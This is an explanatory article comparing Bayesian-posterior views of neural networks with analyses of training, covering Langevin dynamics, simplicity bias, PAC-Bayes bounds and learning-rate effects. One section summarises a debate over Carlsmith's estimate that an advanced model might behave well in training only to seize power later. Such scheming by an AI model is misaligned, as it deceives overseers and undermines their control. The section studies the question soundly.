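# Studying Neural Networks Through the Bayesian Posterior Instead of the Training Process

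## What a Bayesian neural network is and how it differs from a trained one

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. That distribution depends only on the network's architecture, a distribution over weights that the researcher chooses in advance, and the training data. An ordinary trained network has a single setting of the weights, the one it had when an optimisation run stopped. That setting also depends on the random starting weights, the step size, the order of the examples and the length of the run.

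Trained networks are the ones people use, but they are hard to analyse because a mathematician must follow training along a long, noisy path through a space with millions or billions of dimensions. Some researchers therefore study networks drawn at random from the Bayesian posterior, which has a formula, and treat them as stand-ins for trained ones. Researchers disagree about whether this substitution is sound, and much of the disagreement depends on definitions that are easy to confuse.

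### Networks, training and generalisation

A network computes an output f_w(x) from an input x, where w is the full list of weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard case, in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. The number of units in a layer is its width. The architecture defines a family of functions, and w determines which one the network computes. Many settings of w give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes w but not the function. This many-to-one mapping from weights to functions is called the parameter-function map.

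Training begins with n examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i, and a loss L(w) that measures how badly the outputs miss the labels. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating the step

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient ∇L from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is cheaper and adds noise.

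Neural networks are meant to generalise, which means having low error on new examples from the same source as the training data. Practitioners measure this on a test set kept out of training. A low training loss does not guarantee generalisation. Even a two-layer network can fit any labels once it has more weights than training examples, and the many weight settings that fit the training set give different predictions on new inputs. Something besides the data has to select among these settings, and it is usually called inductive bias. A trained network gets its inductive bias from the architecture, the initial weights and the training algorithm together, while a Bayesian neural network gets it from the architecture and the prior distribution over weights, which is chosen before seeing the data.

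### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The distribution chosen in advance is the prior, π(w). It usually gives each weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero, and a draw from it looks much like a freshly initialised network. In large networks, the width of these Gaussians determines whether the hidden layers learn anything.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels if w were the true setting. Suppose each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Then the likelihood of one label is proportional to

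exp(−(y_i − f_w(x_i))² / 2σ²).

For independent examples the likelihoods multiply, so the exponents add, and the likelihood of the whole training set is exp(−L(w)) up to a constant, with

L(w) = (1/2σ²) Σ_i (y_i − f_w(x_i))².

Squared loss is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian likelihood, so training with it implicitly treats the labels as having Gaussian noise. Smith and Le (2017) explain in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is likewise the negative logarithm of the likelihood given by the network's class probabilities.

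Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior:

p(w | data) = π(w) exp(−L(w)) / Z.

The constant Z, called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not affect the relative probabilities of different weights, but it measures how well the model as a whole accounts for the data. Smith and Le fitted a logistic regression with 785 parameters to 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With weak regularisation, the model memorised random labels perfectly, but it also fitted the true labels and generalised from them. The evidence, which they computed from the training set alone, distinguished the two cases. For random labels it was always lower than the evidence for a model that guesses at random, while for true labels it was higher over a range of regularisation strengths.

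Most work on the subject uses a slightly more general object, the tempered posterior:

p_T(w) ∝ π(w) exp(−L(w)/T).

The number T is the temperature, and T = 1 gives the standard posterior. Suppose two settings of the weights have equal prior density and losses of 2 and 5. The setting with the lower loss is about 20 times as probable as the other at T = 1, and about ten trillion times as probable at T = 0.1. As T goes to infinity, the posterior approaches the prior. As T goes to zero, the posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss, and the prior determines their relative probabilities.

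For squared loss, a posterior at temperature T with label noise variance σ² is identical to one at temperature 1 with variance Tσ², so lowering the temperature is equivalent to assuming less label noise. When the data come from a source with known noise, only one temperature is correct. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives it for a particular model by matching the two exponents.

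Physicists write β for 1/T, and some authors define L as an average over examples where others use a sum, which moves a factor of n between L and β. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the form π(w) exp(−βL(w)) for the learner. To measure how hard a target function is, they use a related quantity with a hard cutoff, the prior probability that a random network has a loss below some tolerance ε.

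### The most probable weights, a single sample and an average

People speak of "the Bayesian network" when they may mean any of several things.

The most probable setting of the weights is the peak of the posterior density. With a Gaussian prior of variance s², finding the peak means minimising L(w)/T + |w|²/(2s²), which is ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Smith and Le note this equivalence at the start of their argument. However, typical draws from a distribution can be far from its peak. For a million independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where all the weights are zero, but practically every draw lies at a distance of about 1,000 from that point, because there is far more volume at that distance than near zero.

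Another is a posterior sample, which is one network with weights drawn at random from the posterior. A sample has specific weights w and computes a specific function, so it is the natural counterpart of one training run. Vaintrob's post *generalization and infinite width*, which explains the work with Hänni, defines the generalisation loss this way, as the expected test error of one model sampled from the tempered posterior.

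The last is the averaged prediction. For a new input x, it is the average of f_w(x) over every w, weighted by the posterior. Bayesian theory recommends making predictions this way. The result is an ensemble of networks, and there may be no single setting of the weights that reproduces it.

For squared loss an exact relation connects the last two. Let μ be the averaged prediction at some input, v the variance of the samples' predictions around μ, and y the correct answer. A sample predicts μ + δ, where δ averages to zero. Its squared error is

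(μ + δ − y)² = (μ − y)² + 2δ(μ − y) + δ².

On averaging over samples the middle term vanishes and δ² becomes v, which leaves

expected error of one sample = error of the averaged prediction + v.

*Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) presents the bias-variance decomposition of a posterior, in which the average squared error of the samples equals the squared error of their average prediction plus their variance. If the correct answer is 1 and the samples predict 0.6 or 1.0 with equal probability, the average prediction is 0.8, with squared error 0.04. The samples have squared errors of 0.16 and 0, or 0.08 on average, and the extra 0.04 is their variance. A single sample can have a smaller error than the average prediction, but the mean error of the samples cannot be smaller.

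Comparing a Bayesian average with one trained network mixes the effect of changing the distribution over networks with the benefit of averaging. A fair comparison is between the average and an ensemble of trained networks, or between one posterior sample and one trained network.

### Langevin dynamics

The definitions so far give no procedure for drawing a sample. Langevin dynamics supplies one, and it looks very much like training. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to every step of gradient descent:

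w ← w − η∇U(w) + √(2ηT) ξ, with U(w) = L(w) − T log π(w).

Here ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. For a Gaussian prior, the term −T log π(w) is again weight decay.

To see where this leads, imagine a great many copies of the network, all following the rule with different noise, and let q(w) be the density of copies at w. With a single weight and very small steps, two currents move the copies about. The gradient produces a drift of −U′(w)q(w) towards lower U. The noise produces a diffusion of −Tq′(w), from crowded regions to sparse ones. The density stops changing when the currents cancel everywhere:

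U′(w)q(w) + Tq′(w) = 0.

Dividing by Tq(w) gives (log q)′ = −U′/T, so q(w) is proportional to exp(−U(w)/T), which equals π(w) exp(−L(w)/T), the tempered posterior. This result does not depend on where the copies started. Helias and colleagues carry out the same derivation for any number of weights using the Fokker-Planck equation, the general law for how such densities evolve.

This is why papers often use the two descriptions interchangeably. For example, *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Mingard, Nam and Louis, 2025) refers to the Bayesian posterior of networks "trained with" Langevin dynamics. "Trained" is best read here as meaning that the process has run until its distribution no longer changes.

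*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which used the method to check a theory of a small attention network, notes that the prior variance of a weight equals T divided by its weight decay. Lowering T to reduce the noise, while keeping weight decay fixed, therefore narrows the prior as well as cooling the posterior. The steps must also be tiny. Lavie and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and to save time they started from networks already trained with Adam, a variant of SGD. This shortcut is legitimate in principle because the method's long-run distribution does not depend on the starting weights.

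They also point out that the order of two limits can matter. Running the process forever and then lowering the noise to zero gives the cold posterior. If the noise is removed first, the process becomes plain gradient descent, which can stay stuck in a poor local minimum that the posterior would almost never visit. Some Adam runs did get stuck with one of their two kinds of attention. Lavie and colleagues identified those runs by their loss alone and discarded them before comparing the rest with the theory, so the agreement they report is between the posterior and successful training runs.

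SGD is noisy too, but its noise differs from Langevin noise, so it need not sample the posterior. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes that discretised Langevin dynamics has the same form as SGD, apart from the source of the noise. Langevin noise is equally strong in every direction and at every w. The noise in SGD comes from the choice of batch, and Smith and Le point out that it is stronger in some directions than in others and changes with the weights. According to *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025), Chaudhari and Soatto showed in 2018 that the long-run distribution of SGD follows the training loss if and only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists the assumptions needed to get from SGD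 to a tempered posterior: small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and a noise covariance that varies slowly with the weights and can be replaced by a constant. The temperature is then proportional to the learning rate divided by the product of batch size and data set size. The link between SGD and the posterior is therefore an approximation that needs testing, unlike the link between Langevin dynamics and the posterior, which is a theorem.

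The posterior describes an idealised end state of training but not the path to it. Helias and colleagues, who work with it throughout, list curriculum learning, transfer learning and learning from a stream of examples among the topics that a stationary distribution such as the posterior cannot address.

### Early history

The approach has roots in physics and statistics. Helias and colleagues credit Elizabeth Gardner with the founding step in physics. In the late 1980s, Gardner calculated how many patterns a perceptron, a network with a single layer, can store by treating its weights like the particles of a physical system. Around 1990, Esther Levin, Naftali Tishby and Sara Solla, and soon afterwards Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Tishby, extended these methods to learning from examples. They studied networks with probability proportional to exp(−loss/T), which is where the word "temperature"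 comes from. In statistics, Smith and Le name David MacKay as the first to apply Bayesian model comparison to neural networks, in 1992. MacKay approximated the posterior by a Gaussian around a trained solution. In a 1995 doctoral thesis, Radford Neal sampled the posterior directly by computer simulation and showed that very wide networks with one hidden layer become Gaussian processes under suitable priors.

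### A network with two weights

A network small enough to solve by hand shows how a Bayesian neural network differs from a trained one. Let f(x) = abx, with a uniform prior over the square where the weights a and b both lie between −1 and 1. The function depends only on the product ab, so all the points on a curve ab = constant give the same function.

The prior is flat over weights but far from flat over functions. The product of two such weights, ab, has density −½ ln|ab|, which grows without limit as ab approaches zero. About 5.6% of the prior has ab within 0.01 of 0, roughly eight times the 0.69% that has ab within 0.01 of 0.5. The product is near zero whenever either weight is small, and these points form a cross along both axes of the square. It is near 0.5 only when both weights are at least about 0.5 in size, and these points form two thin strips in opposite corners. A function's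 weight volume is the prior probability of all the weights that compute it, exactly or within a tolerance.

Enough training data can outweigh this preference. Suppose every training example has x = 1 and y = 0.5, and the assumed label noise has standard deviation 0.5. Each example then multiplies the posterior odds of ab = 0.5 over ab = 0 by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After one example, the band around 0 is still about five times as probable as the band around 0.5, but after ten, the band around 0.5 is about 18 times as probable as the band around 0.

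Now let the temperature be so low that only ab = 0.5 survives, and compare training with the posterior. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On the loss ½(ab − 0.5)² it obeys

da/dt = −(ab − 0.5)b and db/dt = −(ab − 0.5)a.

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b, then subtracting, cancels the right-hand sides, so a² − b² never changes. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) calls this quantity the imbalance. A run from (0.8, 0.1) has imbalance 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.63 throughout. Only one point with positive weights has that imbalance and satisfies ab = 0.5. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) give a closed formula for this point in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, which here yields about (0.95, 0.53). A run from (0.1, 0.8) ends at about (0.53, 0.95), and one from (0.3, 0.3)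 ends at about (0.71, 0.71).

The cold posterior has no starting point, and its samples spread along the whole curve ab = 0.5 inside the square, on both branches, so half of them have two negative weights. The spread is uneven because, for a given a, the values of b that bring ab within a small tolerance of 0.5 fill an interval whose length is proportional to 1/|a|. The density of |a| is therefore proportional to 1/|a| between 0.5 and 1. The median of |a| is about 0.71, and half of all samples have |a| between 0.59 and 0.84. About 7% have |a| at least as large as the run from (0.8, 0.1) produced.

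The same example shows how the meanings of "the Bayesian network" differ. There is no single most probable setting of the weights, because every point on the curve is equally probable. Each sample computes 0.5x, and so does the averaged prediction. Averaging the weights would be a mistake, because the two branches of the curve cancel. Both average weights are zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

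Real training follows gradient flow only roughly. With finite steps, each update multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²(ab − 0.5)², so the imbalance always changes in the same direction, towards flatter solutions, as *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) observes. The effect is small, about one per cent over the whole run from (0.8, 0.1) at a step size of 0.1. Batch noise can have a much larger effect. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) compares three procedures on a two-weight network of this kind with noisy labels. Gradient descent kept the imbalance fixed, and SGD drove it to zero. Gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, as in Langevin dynamics, let it wander without limit, because nothing in that run acted as a prior to confine the weights. With a target product of 0.5 and noisy labels, the final imbalance under SGD would therefore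 also not depend on its starting value, but SGD would settle near |a| = |b| = 0.71, while posterior samples remain spread along the curve. With noise-free labels, the batch noise vanishes as the fit becomes exact, and part of the original imbalance can survive.

Such conserved quantities constrain the end point less tightly in larger networks. Nguyen and Montúfar show that if a and b become 2 × 2 matrices, the conserved quantities narrow the solutions to a one-parameter family rather than a single solution, although the exact starting weights still determine which one gradient flow reaches. They also tracked the corresponding quantities in a small language model over 20,000 SGD updates. Many drifted less than comparison quantities not covered by a conservation law, though in parts of two layers this held only for the first 5,000 updates.

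In the two-weight network none of this affects predictions, because every solution computes 0.5x. Adding one weight can change that. Suppose the network has two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = abx₁ + acx₂, with c also uniform between −1 and 1, and x₂ is zero in all the training examples. Then c has no effect on the training outputs, and gradient flow never changes it. If c starts at 0.4, the run from (0.8, 0.1) predicts 0.38 for the new input (0, 1), and the run from (0.1, 0.8) predicts 0.21, although both fit the training data perfectly. The average posterior prediction is 0, and individual samples vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.42. If the starting weights are also drawn at random from the prior, the predictions of trained networks vary around 0 too, and the question is how closely the two distributions agree.

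## The case for studying the posterior instead of training

Researchers who study the posterior instead of training make a modest claim and a strong one, and one can accept the first without the second. The modest claim is methodological: the posterior can be analysed mathematically, and its properties are a useful guide to trained networks. The strong claim is that trained networks generalise because simple functions take up far more volume in weight space than complicated ones, so almost any procedure that fits the training data will find a simple function, and the details of SGD matter little.

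### The posterior as an idealised model

The main attraction of the posterior is that it does not depend on the optimiser. Helias and colleagues chose it because they wanted a framework "agnostic of the learning rule". The posterior is the same for two laboratories that train the same network with different optimisers, even though their training runs differ.

In physics terms, Bayesian learning corresponds to thermostatics, the study of systems in equilibrium, and SGD corresponds to thermodynamics in the literal sense, the study of how systems change. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas at rest without tracking individual molecules. Similarly, the constant Z in Bayes' rule, which physicists call the partition function, contains much information about the posterior. For example, differentiating log Z with respect to 1/T gives minus the average training loss of posterior samples.

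The same tools show how a network can switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another. Suppose a group of weight settings all have loss L and together have prior probability V. Their share of the posterior is proportional to V exp(−L/T), which equals exp(−F/T) with

F = L − T log V.

This F is the free energy of the group. A group can have a low free energy because it fits the data well or because it fills a large volume. For example, at T = 1, a crude solution might have volume 10⁻³ and a loss of 0.1 per training example, while an exact solution has volume 10⁻⁹ and no loss. With 100 examples, the crude solution is about 45 times as probable as the exact one. The two are equally probable at about 138 examples, and at 180 the exact solution is about 66 times as probable. Helias and colleagues describe phase transitions of this kind, in which the number of training examples has the role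 that temperature has in the freezing of water.

van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, used the approach to ask which neurons respond to which classes. They took the temperature to zero, so that every posterior sample fits the training data. In networks with S-shaped units, large groups of neurons shared the same pattern of responses. In networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, a few neurons carried the whole task. The theory predicted these patterns from the architecture, prior and data, and samples from the posterior confirmed them. Whether SGD produces the same patterns is a separate question.

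In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan defend studying the posterior, even though nobody trains networks this way, on the grounds that every interpretation of a network relies on some idealisation. A researcher who claims to understand a mechanism in a network means that they understand it in a simplified model, and that the real network behaves much like that model. Their main example is modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a trained network and found that it used a trigonometric method. Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel later calculated the distribution of single neurons in the posterior of a very wide network for the same task, and found a closely related trigonometric method. They also predicted the amount of data at which the network switches from memorising to generalising.

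This supports the modest claim well, although one task is not enough to show how often the idealisation works. The convenience is also mostly theoretical. Exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm performs it efficiently in every case, and researchers have to approximate it for large networks.

### Simple functions and weight volume

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) made the strong claim in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. They started from the fact that networks able to memorise random labels still generalise when the labels are real. They doubted that SGD was a sufficient explanation, because earlier experiments had found that plain gradient descent, which has no batch noise, generalises within a few percentage points of SGD, so they looked at the parameter-function map instead.

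Their theoretical argument comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a broad class of maps, the probability that a random input produces the output x obeys

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b),

where K(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. If a is 1, every ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling on the probability by a factor of 1,024. The map must itself be simple to describe, it must be nonlinear, and it must have many more inputs than outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the parameter-function map meets these conditions, since a short program can read a list of weights and evaluate the network. The bound does not prove that a map favours some outputs over others. It limits the form that such a bias can take, so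 they had to measure the bias by experiment.

They used a network small enough to identify every function it computes. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one output of 0 or 1. The 128 possible inputs allow 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, nearly all of which the network can express. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

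If all functions had been equally probable, practically none would have appeared twice. Instead, the frequencies followed Zipf's law, with no adjustable constants. The function of rank r had probability close to

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) = 1 / (88.7r).

The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1.1%, and the million most common together account for about 16% of the prior. If the law holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can directly cover only about ten orders of magnitude. Even so, the bias is far greater than the eightfold difference between the two bands in the two-weight network.

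Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that every function with a high probability was simple. They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured its complexity by how well the string compressed. They found similar relationships when they measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, or by how often changing one input changes the output. Changing the prior over weights had little effect on the overall distribution of probabilities.

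Such a bias helps only if the function to be learned is simple too. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on more complex targets, its error on unseen inputs rose. On random targets it did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. The strong claim therefore assumes that the patterns people want networks to learn are far from random.

The argument also assumes that SGD, in their words, "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly", meaning that it finds functions roughly in proportion to their weight volume. The match does not need to be exact. If training made some complicated function a thousand times more likely than its volume implies, a simple function with 10²⁰ times the volume would still be far more likely. But the argument fails if training distorts the probabilities by as much as the volumes differ, and measurements of the prior alone cannot rule that out.

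Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption on the same small network, with training sets of 118 examples. They compared how often training found each function with that function's probability under an approximate posterior, and the two agreed closely, with some scatter. The test was narrow because, if the 118 examples are all different, only ten inputs remain unseen and 1,024 functions fit the training set. Ordinary SGD also failed to reach zero training error, so they used Adam and a variant of SGD that picks badly fitted examples more often. With a narrower prior, the agreement was much worse. Mingard and colleagues later made this comparison on larger problems.

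### From weight volume to a bound on the error

Valle Pérez and colleagues used PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to connect the bias with generalisation. Let U be the set of functions that label all m training examples correctly, and let P(U) be its prior probability. P(U) is the evidence when the likelihood is 1 for functions in U and 0 for all others.

A large P(U) leads to good predictions for the following reason. Call a function bad if its error rate on new examples is above ε. A bad function labels m random examples correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets, the bad functions that survive therefore hold less than (1 − ε)^m of the prior. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, they hold less than (1 − ε)^m/δ. All the surviving functions together hold P(U), so bad functions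 make up less than

(1 − ε)^m / (δ P(U))

of the posterior. More data shrinks the numerator exponentially. If P(U) shrinks more slowly, good functions come to dominate.

The version that Valle Pérez and colleagues used bounds ε, now the average error rate of posterior samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

If m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, then ln(2m/δ) is 12.9. If a random network labels the whole training set correctly with probability e^(−1426), or about 10⁻⁶¹⁹, the right-hand side is (1426 + 12.9)/9999 = 0.144. Even this minute probability guarantees that ε is at most 1 − e^(−0.144), or 13.4%. Flipping a coin for each label would succeed with probability 2^(−10,000), or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, which gives a bound of just over 50%, useless for a problem with two classes.

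Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks with SGD on 10,000 images from each of three data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). They merged each data set's ten classes into two. All the networks reached zero training error.

| Data set | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
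| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are loose, and the last is worse than guessing, but they rank the data sets correctly. They also rose with the test error when the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones. Many earlier bounds for networks of this size were above 100%.

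These figures are not strict guarantees for the trained networks. The theorem covers posterior samples, so applying it to SGD requires assuming that training approximately samples from the posterior. Valle Pérez and colleagues also could not compute P(U) exactly. They treated the network as infinitely wide, which turns the prior over functions into a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. They then made a further approximation to handle the two-class labels.

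The choice of prior is a more serious difficulty. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the weights of networks trained with SGD and found about a tenth of the variance they had assumed. A prior with the measured variance gave bounds above 50% even for clean labels. They note that the best prior need not have the same variance as trained weights. But they also suggest that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than weight volume alone would, which would make training part of the explanation.

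### Narrow teachers

The Boolean experiment showed that simple functions have large weight volumes, but not why. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) gave a mechanism and formalized it as a theorem in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. They assume that some narrow teacher network produces all the labels and that a much wider student network has to learn them.

Their proof uses a procedure called Guess and Check. Draw students from the prior one after another, and keep the first that labels all N training examples correctly. That student is exactly one posterior sample. Let p be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. Such a student turns up after about 1/p draws, and it always passes the check, so the search rarely lasts much longer than that. The draws do not depend on the training data, so one can imagine writing the list of about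 1/p students before seeing any examples. A student on the list with an error rate above ε passes all N checks with probability at most e^(−εN). The chance that any such student passes is then at most about e^(−εN)/p, which becomes small once N exceeds ln(1/p)/ε. The search length is random, and handling it carefully gives the full condition: a posterior sample has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

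N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

We still need to show that p is not too small. Suppose the student has one hidden layer and no bias terms, and each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The student computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's units and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any values, because those units don't affect the output.

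For example, suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden units, the student has 1,000, and Q = 16. The student has 101,000 weights. Copying the teacher fixes 1,500 of them (the 500 weights into five hidden units and all 1,000 outgoing weights) and leaves the other 99,500 free. So p is at least 16^(−1500), and about 42,000 examples are enough for an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence. A standard bound that treats every setting of the student's weights as a separate hypothesis would require 2.8 million examples.

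This proof relies on redundancy. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate it with programs written as bit strings, where the computer ignores everything after an "END" marker. A 20-bit program, counting the marker, makes up 1 in 2²⁰ of all strings, whether the strings are 100 or 1,000 bits long. If the language did not allow padding after the marker, every valid program would be equally probable, so short programs would have no advantage. The simplicity bias therefore comes from how weights encode functions, and a different encoding could remove it.

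In deeper networks, the required number of examples grows faster with the student's width, unless each unit has its own scaling weight that can switch it off. Many practical architectures have such weights, and with them the number of examples grows only linearly with width. For continuous weights, Buzaglo and colleagues proved a similar theorem for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that the training examples are at least a minimum distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. In their experiments with Gaussian data, this distance was so small that the theorem gave no improvement.

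The main assumption is that a narrow teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be to explain the performance of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. At an error rate of 25%, the teacher could have only a twentieth as many channels in each layer as ResNet50, and about 159,000 weights. They could not check whether such a network exists, because narrow networks are much harder to train directly than wide ones.

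The theorem also does not cover SGD. It shows that networks with high test error make up an exponentially small share of the weight settings that fit the data, so a training method that generalises badly must be strongly biased towards that share. Buzaglo and colleagues do not establish when practical methods have this bias.

### A bound that holds throughout training

Langevin dynamics, gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, samples the posterior only after a very long run. In *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) showed that the posterior can still constrain the process at every earlier time. They assume that the starting weights come from the prior π. Let p_t be the distribution of the weights at time t and p_∞ the tempered posterior. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Kullback-Leibler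 divergence, KL(q‖p), the average of log(q/p) under q.

A version of the second law of thermodynamics guarantees that KL(p_t‖p_∞) never increases, since applying the same random update to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. Write ⟨L⟩_t for the average loss at time t. The posterior is π exp(−L/T)/Z, so

KL(p_t‖π) = KL(p_t‖p_∞) − ⟨L⟩_t/T − log Z.

By the second law, the first term on the right is at most its starting value, KL(π‖p_∞), which equals ⟨L⟩_0/T + log Z. The two log Z terms cancel, leaving

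KL(p_t‖π) ≤ (⟨L⟩_0 − ⟨L⟩_t)/T.

The distribution over weights can therefore move away from the prior only as far as the fall in the loss, divided by the temperature, allows. PAC-Bayes theory converts this into a limit on overfitting. Let ℓ be the average loss per example at the start of training. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training examples, the expected test error exceeds the expected training error by at most

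√(ℓ/(2T) + ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

Neither the number of weights nor the length of training appears in this expression. Several earlier bounds for Langevin dynamics grew with the size of the gradients during training, or exponentially with 1/T.

The bound's usefulness depends on the temperature. For two classes, ℓ is typically about 0.7. At the standard temperature of 1, the bound then allows a gap of up to 0.59 between test and training error, which rules out almost nothing. At T = 10, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.19. Harel and colleagues found temperatures at which small networks learned four two-class problems and the training error plus the bound stayed below 50%, though the bounds were far from tight.

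The theorem assumes very small steps, noise of equal strength in every direction, and weight decay that matches the distribution of the starting weights. SGD's batch noise is not equally strong in every direction, and it may be confined to so few directions that the divergence from the prior becomes infinite. The bound applies to an average over runs. The version for a single run replaces the average starting loss with the largest possible one, which can be enormous.

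This result supports the modest claim more than the strong one. It shows that the formula for the posterior can give information about a process that has not reached the posterior. But the result limits only the gap between training and test error, and it applies equally to random labels, where a small gap means the network fails to fit the training data. Explaining why networks reach a low error on real data still requires a reason why good solutions are easy to find, such as the bias towards simple functions.

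### Predicting a model's goals by counting solutions

A dispute in AI alignment depends on the same question. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers whether an advanced model might behave well in training only as a strategy for gaining power later, and puts the probability at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods. One argument he considers is that very many goals would lead a model to scheme in this way, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well without scheming. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. In one experiment on adding four-digit numbers, almost all of the functions that fit the 992 training problems give wrong answers elsewhere, yet trained networks do generalise. Several commenters replied that one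 should count settings of the weights instead of functions, since simple functions have many more of them. This correction explains why networks can add, but it does not settle whether they scheme. Some of the commenters expect unwanted goals to dominate even after the correction, while others doubt that counting contributes anything once it is made. The corrected argument relies on the strong claim, because it predicts what training will find from the volume that each kind of solution fills. It also requires estimates of those volumes for goals, which are much harder to define and measure than the functions of a network with seven inputs.

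## The case that training cannot be left out

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept that trained networks favour simple functions that generalise well, but doubt that the posterior explains why. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they hold that working out how this bias arises requires "taking a close look at the nature of the training process". They expect the answer to depend on particular properties of neural networks and natural data. They call their proposed theory learning mechanics because it would describe how weights move during training much as mechanics describes how bodies move, with gradients in place of forces.

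Simon and colleagues also dispute the main reason for turning to the posterior, that training is too hard to analyse. They reply that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers know the update rule exactly, can record every weight and gradient, and can repeat a run as often as they like. Training is hard to analyse because it is complex, and theorists have already reduced some of that complexity. For example, they worked out how the learning rate should change with a network's width, so engineers can now tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. No theory of the posterior could have produced that result, because the posterior has no learning rate.

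Simon and colleagues regard Bayesian approaches as complementary to their own. The disagreement is about how much the posterior leaves out and whether any of that changes a network's predictions.

### Learning rate and batch size

In a valley of the loss with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If h is above 2/η, the weights overshoot by more at every step and cannot settle. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which Jeremy Cohen and coauthors trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with plain gradient descent. The sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, rose to 2/η and then stayed near it. A higher learning rate therefore kept the weights in flatter regions. Cohen and coauthors later found that gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature closely predicts the whole path of training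 for several optimisers, as long as each step uses all the data. The optimiser's settings determine the form and strength of the penalty. In SGD, smaller batches also lead to flatter solutions.

The posterior also gives more probability to flat regions, because they have more volume, but ranking solutions by volume can give a different order from ranking them by sharpness. Near a minimum with curvatures h₁ and h₂ in two directions, the volume of low-loss weights is proportional to 1/√(h₁h₂). A minimum with curvatures 4 and 0.01 therefore has about seven times the volume of one with curvatures 2 and 1, and about seven times the posterior probability if the two fit equally well. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.6 can settle only where every curvature is below 2/0.6, or about 3.3, so it can settle at the second minimum but not the first.

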